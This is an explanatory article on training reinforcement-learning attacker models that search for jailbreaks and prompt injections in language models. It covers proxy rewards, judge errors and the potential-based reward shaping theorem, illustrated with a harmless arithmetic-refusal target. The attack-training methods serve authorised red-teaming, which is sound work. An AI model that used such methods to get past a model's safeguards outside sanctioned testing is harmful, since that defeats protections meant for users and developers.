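# Reward shaping for automated jailbreak attackers, and what happens when the reward is a proxy

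## How an automated attacker is trained and what it is meant to find

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Attacks on large language models are mostly text. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in an email, web page or file that a model reads for a user. It works if the model obeys it instead of the user. People used to write nearly all such attacks by hand, but developers now also train language models to write them. The *attacker* is the model that writes the inputs, the *target* is the model or application under test, and the *judge* is whatever scores the target's reply, often another model.

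Developers usually train the attacker by reinforcement learning: it makes an attempt, receives a score (the *reward*), and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The tester wants to find attacks that make the target produce something its rules should withhold. Such successes are rare against a well-defended model and hard for software to recognise, so testers tend to use a *proxy reward*, based on something easier to measure and more frequent, such as a judge's grade or the reply's resemblance to a known bad answer. Some proxies only speed up the search, but others change which attack earns the most reward, and the tester ends up with an attacker that scores well and finds very few real failures. *Reward shaping* is the practice of adding rewards to the original one so that learning goes faster, and there is a body of theory on when the additions are safe.

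### Why developers attack their own models

The main reason to automate attacks is volume. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its attacker of the same name, human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they cannot supply enough attacks, or enough variety, to train a model. OpenAI ran GPT-Red on a replica of an existing prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The attacker found working attacks in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) caution in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper on the same system, that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that the model does not consider.

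Developers train against fixed test sets until models score near the ceiling. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that this may create a "false sense of security". A trained attacker can instead adapt to the particular model it faces.

Developers then use the attacks to improve their models and safeguards. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the cycle for a browser agent, a model that reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, engineers train a new version of the agent against it and use the record of the attack to improve monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI later used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Anthropic's Anvil system uses Claude to search for jailbreaks in the company's own models and to design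 better safeguards, according to *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026).

The tester gets both the attacks and an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks, or of attacked requests, that a scorer counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally supplied examples of what can go wrong, and that researchers increasingly use the rate to argue that one model is safer than another or that a fix worked. One confirmed successful attack is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, but these comparisons require an accurate count.

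### One round of training

The process is easier to follow with a harmless example. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) instructed LLaMA 3.1 70B not to answer mathematics questions, and it refused more than 99% of a set of grade-school problems. A successful attack on such a model harms nobody, anyone can check the answers, and running the same model without the instruction shows how well it can solve the problems. The example used here is therefore a target instructed to refuse arithmetic and an attacker whose goal is a worked answer to 17 × 24.

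Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, describe a typical round in a system they built at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. A goal generator picks four goals and defines success for each. The attacker writes twelve attacks per goal, 48 in all. Each attack goes to the target, and the target's reply goes to a judge, which scores the reply from 0 to 1 against the attack's goal. The software discards near-duplicates and any attack whose score came from a technical fault. It then updates the attacker on the rest, loads the new version and starts the next round. The reported runs last 50 rounds.

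The update is called *group-relative* because it compares each attack with the other attacks on the same goal. Suppose two of the twelve attempts at 17 × 24 earn a reward of 1 and the other ten earn 0, so the mean is 1/6. Liu and colleagues subtract the mean from each reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation plus 0.1, which gives each success a value of about +1.8 and each failure about −0.35. Training then raises the probability of text with positive values and lowers the probability of text with negative values.

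GPT-Red's training follows the same outline, but the targets train at the same time, so the attacker faces improving opponents. The attacker can also practice against the target before submitting a final attack, and only that attack counts. An attack that breaks the rules of the exercise, for instance by altering something a real adversary could not access, earns 0 even if it works on the target.

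### State, action, policy and return

In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) define the reinforcement learning terms for this loop when the attacker holds a conversation. The *state* is the goal and the dialogue so far, including the attacker's private reasoning. The *action* is the attacker's next message and the reasoning that precedes it. An *episode* runs from the first message until the judge reports a success or the conversation reaches its limit, which is five turns in most of their experiments. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Here it is the attacker model, whose weights determine the probability of each possible next message.

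A *single-turn* attacker sends one message, so its episode has one action. A *multi-turn* attacker sees the target's replies and can respond to them. In the arithmetic example, a single-turn attacker must get the target to state the product of 17 and 24 with one message. A multi-turn attacker can use four turns for preparation that earns no reward by itself, then ask for the product on the fifth. This kind of planning makes the multi-turn case harder to reward.

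Papers differ in what they count as one step. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text up to that point as the state. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that chooses among a few kinds of rewriting, and a helper model writes the text. A reward "at every step" can therefore mean one per token, one per message or one per rewrite.

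The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 gives a return of 1 if it comes on the first turn and 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, if it comes on the fifth. The *optimal* policy has the highest expected return, so a discount factor below 1 favours attacks that succeed early. Guo and colleagues instead give the whole dialogue a single reward of 1 if any turn succeeds, so an early success earns no more than a late one.

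### When nearly every attempt fails

The simplest reward is 1 if the attack reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse* reward, and against a strong target it can stop training altogether. If all twelve attacks on a goal fail, all twelve rewards equal the mean, every difference is zero, and the update has nothing to work with. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, give the chance that a group of K attacks contains at least one success and one failure, when each attack succeeds with probability s:

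1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of twelve, 93% of groups are informative when the success probability is 20%, but only 1.2% are when it is one in a thousand. When it is zero, no groups are informative, and more computing time does not help. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. They trained attackers directly against each model using two existing methods designed for scarce rewards, and the success rate was 0% in every case.

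Long episodes make matters worse because, even when an attack succeeds, the reward at the end does not show which earlier steps contributed. The attacks that OpenAI looks for in its browser agent can take tens or hundreds of steps.

A *dense* reward gives credit for partial progress. For the arithmetic target, a tester might give 0 for a flat refusal, 0.3 for a reply that explains what multiplication is, 0.6 for one that splits the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 and stops, and 1 for a complete answer. The twelve failures no longer all get the same score, so the attacker can learn from the best of them. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues use a rubric that measures how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses a judge to grade the reply from 0 to 10 on how well it matches the goal (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed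 it is (d), and sets the reward to a(c + d)/200. Because the sum is multiplied by a, a harmful and detailed reply to a different question gets no reward. Padmakumar and colleagues use a reward that is only slightly denser than the sparse one. An output with no readable attack gets the least, a readable attack that fails gets slightly more, and a successful attack gets much more. This teaches the attacker the format, but all readable failures still get the same reward.

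Dense rewards do not always work better than sparse ones. Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained attackers with both kinds against four small open models. The dense reward did slightly better on two Llama models, with success rates of 36.8% to 32.4% and 35.2% to 31.4%. The sparse reward did better on Qwen3-4B, by 63.1% to 46.4%, and on Tiny-aya, by 59.2% to 49.4%. They suggest that dense rewards help against targets that refuse more, where attackers seldom receive a sparse reward, and may mislead the attacker on easier targets. This is plausible, and dense rewards also did better in every test where the team put separate safety filters around the target. But the baseline figures fit this explanation poorly, because unmodified harmful requests succeeded against Qwen3-4B only 16.3% of the time, about as often as against the smaller Llama model and less often than against the larger one. The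 study also measured success largely by similarity to a reference answer, and both rewards were built from that same measure.

### Four levels of success

So far, "success" has meant several different things. Suppose the judge for the arithmetic target flags any reply that contains a calculation, and the attacker's goal is still a worked answer to 17 × 24. Five possible replies would then be classified as follows.

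| Target's reply | Does not refuse | Judge calls it harmful | Achieves the selected goal | Matches the willing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to do arithmetic | no | no | no | no |
| Chats about the history of multiplication | yes | no | no | no |
| Works out 12 × 12 = 144 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Works through 17 × 24 and arrives at 398 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Works through 17 × 24 and arrives at 408 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

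*Non-refusal* is the weakest level and the easiest to check. *Judged harm* depends on the judge as well as the reply. A faulty judge can flag a plain refusal as harmful, so meeting this level does not guarantee non-refusal.

*Goal success* requires the reply to do what the attacker set out to make the target do. Liu and colleagues give a made-up example in which the goal is a chocolate-cake recipe, and the judge records a break when the reply gives out a person's email address and phone number but no recipe. The leak may well need its own fix, but for the recipe goal it is an *off-target success*, meaning that the judge credited a success when the selected goal was not achieved. An attacker can also drift by making the request easier, such as by turning 17 × 24 into 2 + 2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) guards against this in tests of a monitor, a filter that flags suspicious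 inputs. An attack counts only if it passes the monitor and the reply is at least as harmful as a baseline reply to the original request.

*Capability success* means that the target performs as well under attack as it would if it were willing. One reply isn't enough to show this, because willing models make mistakes too. Without the instruction to refuse, LLaMA 3.1 70B answered 93.9% of the grade-school problems correctly, but only 44.5% of the hardest competition problems in the test. The tester therefore has to compare accuracy over many questions. Nikolić and colleagues call the fraction of accuracy lost under attack the *jailbreak tax*. For dangerous subjects, this level of success matters most and is also the hardest to measure, because checking the answers takes expertise and a willing version of the model is often unavailable.

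### What a wrong count costs

A false success sends engineers looking for a vulnerability that does not exist. They try to reproduce the attack, and may retrain the target against it, while real weaknesses go unfixed. In early tests of this kind, Liu and colleagues checked results by hand and found that the reward could indicate more successful attacks than they were able to confirm.

False successes also distort comparisons, because judges' error rates differ between models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is α times the share of real successes the judge catches, plus (1 − α) times the share of failures it wrongly flags as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example with two targets, where exactly half of the attacks succeed on each and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that the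 judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first target, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. A buyer comparing the two measured rates would wrongly conclude that the first model is clearly safer.

Missed successes are harder to notice. A judge that looks for refusals may overlook a reply that gives the product of 17 and 24 and then apologises. During training, the attacker gets no reward for that real break, and the update can steer it away from the attack that worked. An attacker that never learns to attack also records no successes. Yin and colleagues measured a 0% success rate against GPT-5.6-Luna because their attackers had failed to learn. A better-prepared attacker from the same team succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 93.8% of the test cases.

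## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it preserves the best policy

Researchers rewarded agents for partial progress long before language models, and the best-known failure of this approach dates from the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected a net reward on every lap.

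### A bonus that never runs out

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a small example. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal. A forward move now gives −1 + 3 = 2, while a backward move still gives −1. Going straight from the first position to the goal gives a total of 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Stepping back once on the way and forward again adds 1, and the agent can repeat this without limit, so it can always increase its total reward by doing it once more before finishing.

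The reward lacks a penalty for moving back. If each backward move also loses 3, it earns −4, and a step forward and back earns 2 − 4 = −2. The same two moves earned −2 before the designer added anything, so the lap is no more attractive than it was.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, give a general formula for the bonus an agent collects by moving in a loop. The rises in its progress score equal the falls, because the agent ends where it began. A bonus that rewards rises and ignores falls therefore equals half of the score's total movement on each lap. Discounting limits the total bonus but does not remove the incentive to loop. In their grid world, with γ = 0.99, going back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and yields about 0.118. Repeated forever, this yields as much as 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or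 about 2.0, which is on the same scale as the return for reaching the goal. They trained 20 agents with a bonus of this kind, and none learned the task.

An attacker in a conversation could do the same. The rubric for the arithmetic target gives 0 for a refusal, 0.6 for splitting the product into easier ones and 1 for a complete answer. Suppose the tester adds a bonus equal to each rise in this score. An attacker that gets the split on one turn and the answer on the next collects 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If it instead gets the split, a refusal, the split again, another refusal and then the answer, it collects 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2, so the bonus rewards it for provoking refusals.

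### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are free of this problem. Their result concerns *Markov decision processes*, tasks in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action taken. The designer first chooses a *potential function* Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state as an estimate of how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

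F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the *base reward*, the one that defined the task to begin with. The agent gets credit for the potential of the state it enters and pays for the potential of the state it leaves. The discount factor γ has to be the same one that the agent uses to compute its return.

The theorem is that, for any choice of Φ, the policies that are optimal with the extra reward are exactly those that are optimal without it. This property is called *policy invariance*. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping* (2023), Porteus established a similar result in 1975, called the transformation method.

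### Why the extra rewards cancel

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an episode. Call the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and take an episode of three steps. With later rewards discounted in the usual way, the extra rewards add up to

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃)

Substituting the definition of F gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

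γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is

γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

This is a *telescoping* sum. The potential of every intermediate state cancels, because the agent gains it on arrival and loses it on departure. The γ in the definition of F makes the two amounts match, since the agent loses the potential one step later, when rewards are discounted by an extra factor of γ.

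For an episode of T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the episode goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. For episodes that end, the convention is to give final states a potential of zero. Either way, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

The next step is to turn this into a statement about actions. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows some policy from then on. Every episode that continues from s has its return changed by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the average over those episodes changes by that amount too. With shaping, the expected return is therefore

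Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action. In each state, shaping therefore changes every action's value by the same amount, and the action with the highest value stays the same. Since the identity holds for every policy, shaping also preserves the ranking of policies and the differences between their returns, so a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return without shaping still falls 0.1 short with it.

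### Why a bad guess is harmless in the end

The proof holds even when Φ is inaccurate and rewards the agent for entering bad states. An example with γ = 0.9 shows what happens to that extra reward.

Suppose the attacker can open the conversation in two ways. If it opens by getting the target to split 17 × 24 into easier products, its next message gets the answer and a base reward of 1. If it opens with a chat about the history of multiplication, its next message fails and the episode ends with no base reward. The tester's potential function wrongly ranks the chat higher, giving it 0.8 and the split 0.1. The opening state and the end of the episode both have a potential of 0.

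| Opening | Reward scheme | First turn | Second turn | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the product | base reward only | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Split the product | with shaping | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chat about history | base reward only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat about history | with shaping | 0.72 | −0.8 | 0 |

On the first turn, the chat earns eight times as much reward as the split. On the second turn, the attacker loses 0.8, or 0.72 after discounting, which cancels the gain from the first. If the opening state had a potential of 0.5 instead of 0, both returns would fall by 0.5, and the split's return would still be higher by 0.9.

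However, the proof guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the base reward. If that reward comes from a judge that wrongly scores the history chat as a success and gives it a 1, the chat becomes as good as the real answer, and shaping preserves the error. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also distinguishes shaping from schemes in which a learned score replaces the original reward. The theorem doesn't apply to those schemes because training no longer uses the base reward.

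### What follows for other kinds of bonus

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing data features by reinforcement learning, restates in full. If an added reward does not have the potential form, then there are some environment and some base reward for which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it. The converse does not show that this happens in every environment, or in the one that a particular designer cares about. Ng and colleagues write in their abstract that other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made".

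In outline, an added reward without the potential form can change the best policy because it favours some routes over others. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that a bounded added reward has the potential form exactly when all endless routes from the same starting state collect the same discounted total of it. Any other bounded added reward must therefore give a larger total on some route A than on some route B from the same start, say 0.3 against 0.1. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and the base reward's total is 0.1 higher for B. The added reward's total is 0.2 higher for A, so A becomes the better choice.

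Jenner and colleagues show that even if the designer can rule out certain moves between states, potential-based shaping remains the only addition that is safe for every base reward and every environment consistent with the remaining moves. Their proof assumes that wherever two different next states are possible, the agent could have different actions leading to them.

When the base reward is known, we can check whether a bonus preserves the best policy even if it doesn't come from a potential function. In the example with the two openings, suppose the tester replaces the potential function with a bonus of 0.05 for starting the history chat. No potential function could produce this bonus, because it is never subtracted later. But the chat returns only 0.05 and the split returns 0.9, so the best policy stays the same. The bonus changes the best policy only if it exceeds 0.9. *When LLM Reward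 Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, makes a similar point about its own rewards, which lack the potential form and so have no guarantee of preserving the best policy. An agent cannot repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, but the bonus can still change which route is preferable. Bonuses given at every step are riskier because they can make it worthwhile to prolong an episode.

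Most of the dense scores that testers use for automated attackers are not differences in potential. Given the converse, a tester can still use such a score but needs a separate argument, specific to the target and the base reward, that it leaves the best attack unchanged.

### Shaping as a different starting guess

Another way to see why a bad potential function cannot do permanent damage comes from Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003. It concerns *Q-learning*, a method in which the agent keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the agent computes an error

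r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) by a fraction of that error.

Wiewiora compares two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts with Φ(s) for every action in state s. Suppose that both have the same experiences, and that so far they have changed their estimates by the same amounts, written Δ(s, a). The error of the learner with shaping is

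r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Δ(s′, a′) − Δ(s, a)

and the error of the learner without shaping is

r + γ max [Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − [Φ(s) + Δ(s, a)]

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. Both learners therefore make the same update, and their changes remain equal after every later step. In the history chat, the learner with shaping receives 0.72 on the first turn and has an error of 0.72. The other learner receives nothing, but its table already values the chat at 0.8, so its error is also 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

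The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. If the agent chooses actions by comparing their values, the two learners therefore behave identically. This covers the greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest value, and the common variants that sometimes pick another action at random. The potential function can be seen as an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. For tasks with a table, Wiewiora advises skipping the shaping and setting the starting values directly.

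Bahrpeyma warns against extending the result to arbitrary learning rules or to neural networks. For example, an attacker trained by group-relative updates keeps no table of values, so it has no starting estimate for the potential function to replace.

### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed, which is a problem when the estimate of progress comes from a model that improves during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for instance, describes a potential function that the designers refine throughout training. Some researchers used to think that an agent could not converge on a policy until the potential function stopped changing.

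Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. They attach a time to each potential. If the agent arrives in state s at time t and in the next state s′ at time t′, the extra reward is

F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

The sum telescopes as before, because each state's potential appears twice, with the same value and opposite signs. Only the potential of the first state at the starting time remains, so the best action in each state is unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this by giving agents random potentials that never converged. The result also covers shaping that fades out during training, as long as the designer fades the potential itself and keeps to this formula.

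The condition is that the shaping reward uses the same potential for a state when the agent leaves it as when the agent arrived. Suppose the state in which the target has split the product has a potential of 0.1 when the attacker arrives, and an update raises it to 0.5 before the attacker's next message. The software must still subtract 0.1 when the attacker leaves. If it subtracts 0.5, the return of the successful attack drops from 0.9 to 0.54, even though the attack and the base reward are unchanged. The same error can arise when a system stores old steps and later recomputes only part of their reward. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both potentials with the current version of the potential function keeps the correct form for that version, but the agent's reward function then changes slightly with each new version.

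Bahrpeyma argues that the guarantee does not follow for the original task when Φ depends on the learner itself, for example on its current policy. On this argument, the guarantee applies instead to a larger decision process whose states include the learner's internal condition.

Devlin and Kudenko also show that Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes over time, because starting values cannot reflect later changes. The difference affects how the agent explores, but it is temporary for a single agent that eventually reaches the optimal policy.

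### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem describes the best policies, but training may never reach one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential function can slow learning by any amount, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, an attacker that has tried each of the two openings only briefly, and has not yet linked the penalty on the second turn to its choice on the first, is likely to prefer the history chat. More training would correct this, but testers stop after a fixed number of rounds.

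How much shaping helps depends on Φ. The natural choice is the *optimal value* of each state, the expected return of the best policy from there on. With this choice, the best action in every state earns an average shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent does not need to look ahead. Designers do not know these values before training, so they have to estimate them. For a grid in which moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they estimated the remaining steps from the number of flags already collected.

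Even the ideal potential function can fail in practice. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learning agent the true optimal values as potentials on a 25-by-25 grid. When every entry in the agent's table started at 1, or at −1, training did not converge within 100,000 steps. With a start of 1, every untried action looks better than those already tested, so the agent has to work through them all. With a start of −1, the first action it tests looks better than the untried ones even if it is mediocre, so the agent tends to stick with it. With a start of zero, training converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, and a start of 0.01 solved that problem. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of all non-final states. This preserves the designer's ranking of those states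 and compensates for poor starting values, but it can distort the reward for the step that ends the episode.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether shaping that preserves the best policy also helps an agent find it. Their agents had to reach a goal on a small grid by passing through the only gap in a line of wall or lava, and could see only nearby squares. They trained 160 agents, ten for each condition, and changed only the reward. On the lava grid, agents learned faster with a potential based on the length of the shortest open path than with the sparse reward. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, did no better than the sparse reward, even though the theorem applies equally to both potentials.

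The straight-line potential also caused more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training. The potentials were negative until the episode ended and then rose to zero, so any ending, good or bad, gave a large shaping reward. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, and the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping totals are equal and the lava is never the best choice, but an agent that still acts almost at random encounters the large reward first.

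On the grid with a wall, some agents with the shortest-path potential and the narrower field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that a side effect of negative potentials was the cause. At a potential of −1, with γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−1) + 1 = 0.01 per step. Standing still forever gives a discounted total of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as any other route from that state, so it has no long-run advantage, but the reward at each step might hold back an agent in training. They shifted the potentials so that standing still gave a small penalty instead, but some agents still got stuck.

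## What the theorem requires of an attacker's training setup

The proof that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy relies on assumptions about states, episode endings and discounting that attacks on language models often violate. These attacks are short, the score usually comes from the target's last reply, and the common group-relative update compares only the totals of whole episodes. As a result, potential-based shaping often either does nothing or breaks an assumption and changes which attack is best.

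The rules on dialogue histories, episode endings and the ranking of policies have published proofs. The results for single-message attacks, group-relative updates and mismatched discounts are short calculations from the same formula, not published theorems about attackers. The numerical examples with the arithmetic target are invented.

### Scores that can serve as a potential

A potential function assigns a number to a state, so a score of the target's reply can serve as a potential only if the state contains that reply. Guo and colleagues define the state to include the whole dialogue so far, which meets this condition. Once the target has split 17 × 24 into easier products, the next state contains that reply, and the tester can use the rubric's score of 0.6 as that state's potential.

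A tester might prefer a potential that also depends on earlier replies. The best score so far, for example, would not drop if the target split the product and then refused. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such potentials do not change which action is best. They let Φ depend on the history h of states visited so far and showed that shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(h), which is the same whichever action the agent chooses next. In their method, the potential rises by a fixed amount whenever the agent reaches the next subgoal on a list that people supply. Agents learned faster with this method than with the alternatives in two navigation tasks and a robot picking task. For the arithmetic target, the subgoals could be 17 × 20, 17 × 4 and their sum.

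The message that the attacker is about to send is not yet part of the state. Suppose the software rates how promising each message looks and uses this rating, Φ(s, a), in place of Φ(s). The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first message. If one opening message has an expected return of 0.6 and a rating of 0.4, and another has 0.5 and 0.1, their returns with shaping are 0.2 and 0.4, so the worse message has the higher shaped return. Bahrpeyma notes that advice about actions has to change how the agent selects actions, not its reward. Alternatively, the tester can wait until the attacker has sent the message and rate it as part of the next state.

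Many judges are language models that can give the same reply different scores, so the software should score each state only once and store the result.

### The potential must be zero when an episode ends

Over an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The attacker influences where an episode ends but not where it starts. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the potential of the last state can change the best policy. In his example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 chooses between two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, they yield 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

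This is why, by convention, whichever state ends the episode has a potential of zero. The shaping reward for the final step is then minus the potential of the state before it, which cancels the potential remaining in the agent's return. Some similar rules do not work. Grześ had earlier proposed giving the final step no shaping reward. In a three-step episode, this leaves the agent with γ²Φ(s₂), the potential of the last state before the end, so the same problem occurs one step earlier. Ng and colleagues had required zero shaping rewards for actions taken in goal states, which does not specify what the agent receives for entering them.

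The same thing can happen with two attack strategies. Strategy A succeeds in 30% of episodes, and its final replies have a mean score of 0.4. Strategy B succeeds in only 10%, but its final replies look more promising, with a mean score of 0.7. The base reward is 1 for a success, there is no discounting, and the starting state has a potential of 0.

| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return from the base reward | 0.3 | 0.1 |
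| Return with the final score left in | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Return with the final potential set to zero | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Making the scores smaller is not a reliable alternative. If the tester multiplies them all by a factor λ and leaves the final one in, B wins whenever 0.1 + 0.7λ > 0.3 + 0.4λ, or λ > 2/3. This threshold depends on the success rates, which the tester does not know before training.

The rule also covers episodes that stop because they reach a limit. In an attack with a maximum of five turns, the state after the fifth reply needs a potential of zero whether or not the attack has succeeded. Müller and Kudenko explain that shaping normally subtracts each state's potential on the next step, but the final state has no next step. The same state can keep its usual potential when it occurs in the middle of another episode.

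A potential function learned from data will not generally be zero at the end of an episode, so the software has to set it to zero there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* does this and also keeps all other potentials below 0.9. The reward for reaching the goal is 1, so the step into the goal always earns more than 0.1. With larger potentials, that step could earn a negative reward. The total reward would still be correct, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid the step.

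### Attacks that consist of a single message

If the attacker sends one message and the episode ends with the target's reply, the only step leads from the starting state to a final state. Its shaping reward is

γ × 0 − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀)

The starting state contains the goal and any instructions the attacker reads before writing, so every attack on the same goal gets the same shaping reward, whether the target refuses, splits the product or gives the full answer.

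A graded score of the reply can therefore affect a single-turn attacker only by changing the objective. Under the rubric for the arithmetic target, an attack that always gets the split earns 0.6. An attack that gets the answer half the time and a refusal otherwise earns 0.5 on average, even though only this second attack ever succeeds. The same problem applies to Liu and colleagues' training loop, which scores one reply per attack. The graded score may still be the better choice if a sparse reward would teach the attacker nothing, but the tester then needs a reason other than the theorem to believe that the score ranks attacks correctly.

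Even if the tester counts each token as a step, the potential function can't include a score of the target's reply. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) treats text generation this way, with the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state. A message of 200 tokens then has 200 steps, and a potential function could rate the unfinished message at each of them. But the target replies only after the last token, in the final state, where the potential has to be zero. At earlier steps, the potential could include a forecast of the reply.

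When GPT-Red's attacker practises against the target, the replies arrive before the episode ends, so a tester could use the scores of those replies as potentials, but not the score of the reply to the submitted attack.

### Why group-relative updates remove the shaping

A multi-turn attacker passes through intermediate states, and its shaping rewards differ from turn to turn. Whether these differences affect training depends on the update. Mishra and colleagues show that a group-relative update gives every token in an attempt the same credit when the only reward comes at the end. *ProAS* (2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, makes the same point about the steps of an episode. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) describes a version of this update that adds up the rewards from all turns and compares the totals of attempts that share the same instructions and starting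 state.

Because these attempts start from the same state, Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. Let R be the return of one attempt without shaping and M the mean return of its group. With correct shaping, the difference between them is

[R − Φ(s₀)] − [M − Φ(s₀)] = R − M

The standard deviation does not change either, so the same set of attempts gives the attacker exactly the same update with or without shaping. Shaping therefore cannot make learning faster or slower here, although policy invariance alone would allow it to.

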